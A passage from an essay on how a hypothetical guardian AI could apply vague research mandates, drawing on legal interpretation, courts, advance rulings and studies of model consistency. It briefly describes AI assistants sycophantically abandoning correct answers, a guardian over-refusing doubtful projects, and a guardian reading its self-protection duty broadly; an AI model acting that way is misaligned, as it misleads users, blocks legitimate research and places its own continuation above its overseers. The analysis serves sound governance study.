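The three effects of vague criteria would look different in the guardian's records. If the criteria left the guardian free to choose, it would give different verdicts on similar projects. If it treated wrongly approving a project as worse than wrongly refusing one, it would refuse nearly all the doubtful cases. If the criteria deterred researchers from submitting doubtful projects, the only sign would be a shortage of such cases, which would make the guardian look more accurate than it was.

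### When the deciding body gives way

A vague criterion can also let too much through. Benson-Tilsen worried about this with the MIRI agreement's research committee. He thought that if the committee went wrong, it could very easily pretend to have drawn a good boundary. He considered this likely because there could be so much pressure for fewer restrictions, and he asked for examples of bodies that had developed good policies on unclear questions despite strong pressure.

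The committee would face more pressure to approve training than to refuse it. A company that wants to train a new model knows exactly what a refusal will cost it and can hire people to argue its case, while the people the model might harm don't know that they would be the ones harmed. A precise limit on computation would at least give the committee a clear rule to cite when the company complained.

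A guardian has no budget or career to protect, so it might resist pressure from applicants better than a committee would. But *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistants often abandoned a correct answer when a user merely questioned it. Companies have since replaced those assistants and worked on the problem. Still, a mandate that requires open-mindedness gives every applicant a reason to keep objecting, and a guardian trained to please the people it talks to might mistake persistence for a good argument.

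A single vague mandate could over-block and under-block at the same time. A student studying an obscure bacterium would lose her project if she accepted the first refusal. A large company that resubmitted a better-worded application each month might eventually be approved.

### How consistently AI models apply unclear rules

A reader who commented on Goertzel's essay cited Betsy Cooper's suggestion in the *Yale Law Journal* that Watson, the IBM program that won *Jeopardy!*, could help judges who want to follow the ordinary meaning of a law. Judges have to rely on instinct and experience to decide what a word ordinarily means, whereas Watson could measure how people use it. That would leave less room for a judge's own preferences. Cooper did not think Watson should become a judge, partly because it sometimes made errors.

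In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models interpret unclear rules consistently. They observed that companies now train AI models on principles written in ordinary language, which are often ambiguous. Legal systems limit the damage from ambiguity through appeals and settled methods of interpretation, but AI training has no real equivalent.

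The study compared how a panel of simulated interpreters applied the same rules to 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. It then tested two remedies for disagreement. One was to rewrite the rules that caused the most disagreement, much as a legislature amends a law. The other was to leave the rules alone and instruct the interpreters in how to read them, much as courts follow established principles for reading statutes. Both significantly improved agreement. People drafting a mandate could therefore use testing to find many of the ambiguous passages beforehand. Agreement doesn't show that the interpreters are right, though, since a panel could unanimously adopt the broad reading of the self-protection clause.

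In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote scenarios that forced a model to choose between two legitimate principles, and gave them to twelve leading models. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. Disagreement was a strong sign of a problem in the written principles, such as a contradiction or an ambiguous phrase. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the number does not measure how often models disagree in ordinary use.

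A single model can also give inconsistent answers. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme prepared 500 questions from real court cases in which each side had a reasonable argument. They asked leading models each question several times, with randomness set as low as possible, and the models sometimes decided for one party and sometimes for the other. In *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025), Purushothama, Min and colleagues found that changing only the format of a question could reverse a model's answer about what a legal text covered. The models' answers also matched those of ordinary people only weakly or moderately.

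Companies have since replaced the models in these experiments, and the newer ones may be more stable. Better models won't remove all disagreement, because two excellent judges can read an ambiguous sentence differently. A guardian could stay consistent by recording its first answer and repeating it, but that answer might have been due to chance.

Small inconsistencies in the guardian's judgments matter more when it assesses the same project many times, because repeated submissions can get a dangerous project approved and repeated checks can stop a harmless one. Suppose the guardian would normally forbid a dangerous project but has a 5 per cent chance of clearing it on any one reading. If each reading is independent, a company that submits the project 14 times in slightly different words has a better than even chance of approval. If the guardian also checks harmless three-year projects every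 month, with a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping a project at each check, it would stop about 30 per cent of them before they finished.

### Panels, courts and amendments

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* has the fullest set of ideas for settling doubtful cases. The countries that created the night-watchman would explicitly resolve foreseeable disputes beforehand. For disputes that arise later, the post suggests a court-like body of humans, AIs, or humans with AI assistance. It leaves open who would appoint the members but expects that countries could reach a compromise.

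A court could give reasons, which researchers could read and dispute. Its main difficulty would be the number of cases. If only one in a thousand of 3 million projects a year raised a doubtful point, the court would have 3,000 cases, or about 12 every working day. Many judges could handle that load, but they would have to agree with one another. One commenter on the post raised a more basic doubt, that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even though people with little at stake have always been available to serve. The commenter thought AI might supply better judges, but did not find this obvious even if people could align it perfectly.

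The guardian could instead simulate a particular panel of people and do what they would agree on, which would be fast enough to cover every research project in the world. But the simulation would run inside the system whose discretion it was supposed to limit, and the result would depend on whom the designers chose for the panel, what the simulated members knew, and how accurately the guardian simulated them. Outsiders could check the simulation by convening the real people for a random sample of cases and comparing their answers with the simulated ones. If the answers often differed, the guardian could no longer justify its decisions by appealing to the panel.

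The post's other shortcut is for the night-watchman to work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to how much power each has. Its author admits that this formula needs better specification. The method might keep the peace in a border dispute, but it seems a poor way to make decisions about research, since an experiment's danger does not depend on the strength of the country it takes place in. It would also favour laboratories in powerful countries.

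The proposal also includes a way to amend the night-watchman's duties or retire it. Its author thinks this should be difficult and require a consensus of the major powers. The author would not name those powers in the text, because the United States and China may no longer be important in 100 years, and compares naming them to still living under an old treaty that gave great power to the Vatican. But without names, "major power" becomes another vague standard, and somebody has to decide which countries meet it. And if every major power must agree, any one of them can preserve a bad definition that suits it.

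Splitting the night-watchman into several systems, another idea in the post, might do more to limit the self-protection clause. One system would decide what to do, another would check whether the decision is within the mandate, and a third would carry it out. A checking system with no duty to protect the guardian would have less reason to read that duty broadly. However, if all three were trained the same way, they might share the same misreading.

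### Advance rulings and published precedents

Researchers could avoid much of the guesswork if they could ask the guardian before they started. Similarly, a US taxpayer can describe a planned transaction to the tax agency and receive a private ruling, which generally binds the agency if the description was accurate. The agency publishes the rulings with identifying details removed, though other taxpayers cannot rely on them as precedent.

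In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett expected that lawmakers would eventually set only a broad goal and let machines turn it into a specific instruction for each person at the moment of acting. Instead of leaving a driver to interpret "reasonable speed", for example, the car would display the right number for that road in that weather. A guardian AI could do the same for laboratories, so scientists would not have to guess what "threat" meant. This would remove the chilling effect of vague criteria, provided that the guardian ruled quickly and kept to its ruling. But the ruling could still be wrong, and the public would have little to debate, since the law would consist of a vague goal and millions of private rulings.

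Another drawback of advance rulings on dangerous research is that someone could find the limit of what is permitted by submitting a series of slightly different imaginary projects. If the danger depended on a single quantity, each answer would halve the range in which the limit could lie, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The guardian could make this harder by ruling only on real projects from laboratories it could inspect, and by watching for applicants who seemed more interested in the limit than in the research.

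Each published decision with reasons would settle one doubtful case and make similar cases easier to predict, even for people who never asked for a ruling. A guardian might also follow precedent quite faithfully. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy for the defendant had no effect. The reverse was true of the human judges, so a scientist would have found the model's decisions easier to predict. But a system that follows precedent closely will also repeat an early mistake until somebody overrules it, and it will have no precedent to follow in an unforeseen case.

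### Public boundaries and secret ones

For some research, a precise public rule would reveal promising weapons, as a list of closed laboratories would. Greater precision has otherwise looked like an improvement so far, despite the mandate's other problems. But everybody would learn which change to try from a ban on a particular change to one family of viruses, which they would not learn from a vague ban on "dangerous modifications."

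If the guardian kept its precise rule secret, the rule would be as vague as an undefined one to the people who had to follow it. They would have no fair notice of what was forbidden and could not tell whether the guardian was applying its rule or making one up. The secrecy would also discourage all research close to what the rule forbids, because nobody could find out which of it was safe.

Keeping enforcement methods secret doesn't make a rule vague. The US tax agency does not disclose the formula it uses to select returns for audit, but taxpayers can still read the rules that determine what they owe. A guardian could likewise publish what it forbids and conceal how it looks for violations.

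*Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984), by the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen, distinguishes rules that tell the public how to behave from rules that tell officials how to decide. The two need not have the same content if the public doesn't hear what officials are told. A guardian AI could therefore announce a simple prohibition that was deliberately wider than the danger, such as a ban on all enhancement work with a certain group of viruses. It could then privately apply a narrower rule and permit projects that only looked forbidden. Researchers would know which work was certainly allowed, and the announcement would reveal only the general area of the hazard.

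The drawback is that nobody would propose the harmless work between the two boundaries. To recover some of that work, the guardian would have to let scientists apply for exceptions, but its answers would gradually reveal the inner boundary. It could also show the exact rule to a few trusted reviewers, who could confirm that the rule existed and that the guardian was following it. Most scientists would then depend on those reviewers, much as readers of *The Progressive*, who could not see the hydrogen bomb article, had to depend on a judge who had seen it.
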